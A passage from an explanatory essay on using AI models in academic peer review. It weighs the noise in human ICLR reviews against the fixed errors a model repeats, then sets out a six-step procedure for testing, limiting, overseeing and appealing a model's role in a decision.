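Keeping models out of decisions has drawbacks too, because human peer review is slow and inconsistent. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* estimates that the first round of reviews for ICLR 2027 took 188 working years, assuming three hours per review. The paper also simulates accepting the top 32% of submissions by average score. It defines quality as whatever a paper's reviewers agree on. In the simulation, 41% of the accepted papers were not in the top 32% by quality. A paper in the top tenth by quality was rejected one time in four, compared with one in eight in 2023.

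More human reviews wouldn't help much. If every ICLR 2027 paper had received 3.9 reviews, as in 2026, instead of 3.1, reviewing would have taken about 50 more working years. The share of accepted papers that belonged at the conference would have risen only from 58.5% to 60.8%. These figures come from a model of the ratings, not from counts of real mistakes. But hiring committees and funders treat an ICLR acceptance as evidence that a paper is good, so the figures suggest that many careers already depend partly on luck.

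King and Worthington also list delays, bias and undetected errors among the problems with human review. They think AI could make publishing faster and better, but they also see serious risks. Several models from 2026 seem to agree with human reviewers about as well as another human does. Because human reviews are so noisy, an extra opinion that costs a dollar and arrives within a day could be valuable. Human review is far from perfect, so requiring a model to be nearly perfect could leave authors worse off.

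Human reviewers often make errors, which is a strong argument for adding a model's opinion but a weaker one for letting the model decide. Human errors partly cancel out across reviewers and conferences, while a model repeats the same errors. The number of papers a decision covers also matters. In UK research assessment, model scores matched expert results better for whole departments than for single documents, so errors that would be unfair to one author may matter less in an average over many papers.

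Researchers are divided over AI reviews. In the ICML survey, a little over half of respondents supported a trial of clearly labelled AI reviews, but most of these supporters wanted authors to be able to choose whether to have one. About 30% opposed any trial.

### A procedure for one decision

An organisation that wants to use a model's judgement can reduce the risks by taking these steps in order:

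1. Name the decision. "Using AI in peer review" is too vague to test. Sending flagged papers to an extra reviewer and rejecting flagged papers are different decisions, even if the model and prompt are the same. The organisers should write down what the model will produce, who will act on it and what would happen without it.

2. Test that exact task locally. The test needs the same model version, prompt and cut-off as the real process, and papers like those the organisation receives. A good result elsewhere isn't enough, since the judge that Narayanan studied agreed with experts but hardly at all with crowdworkers, and using a judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. Small tests are also very imprecise. If a model finds six of ten flaws, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 26% to 88%; with 60 of 100, it runs from 50% to 70%. Planted flaws can supply enough flawed papers,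 but sound papers are needed to measure false alarms. Human reviewers should do the same test, to show what the model would replace or add to.

3. Set an error limit before seeing the results. Misses and false alarms need separate limits, which should be stricter if the decision is hard to reverse. Suppose the organisers will accept false alarms on at most 5% of sound papers. Even if the model raises none in the test, they need at least 59 sound papers to be 95% confident that it meets the limit, because a model with a 5% rate would get through 59 papers without a false alarm 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹).

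4. Keep a responsible person. This person needs time to read the paper, the authority to overrule the model, and ideally a written opinion from before they saw its answer. The organisers should track how often the person overrules it. In the false-alarm example, 27 of 33 flags are wrong, so an editor who upholds all 33 isn't checking them.

5. Allow appeal. Authors can challenge a decision only if they know that a model contributed to it and can see its specific objections. Someone who wasn't involved in the original decision should hear the appeal. Running the same model again isn't an appeal, because it would probably repeat any fixed error.

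6. Retest when the model changes. As successive versions of Claude Opus showed, a new release can give very different verdicts on the same papers. The organisers should keep a set of test papers private, run every new version or prompt on it, and stay with the old version until the new one meets the error limit. If the supplier withdraws the old version first, people should make the decision without a model until the test is finished.
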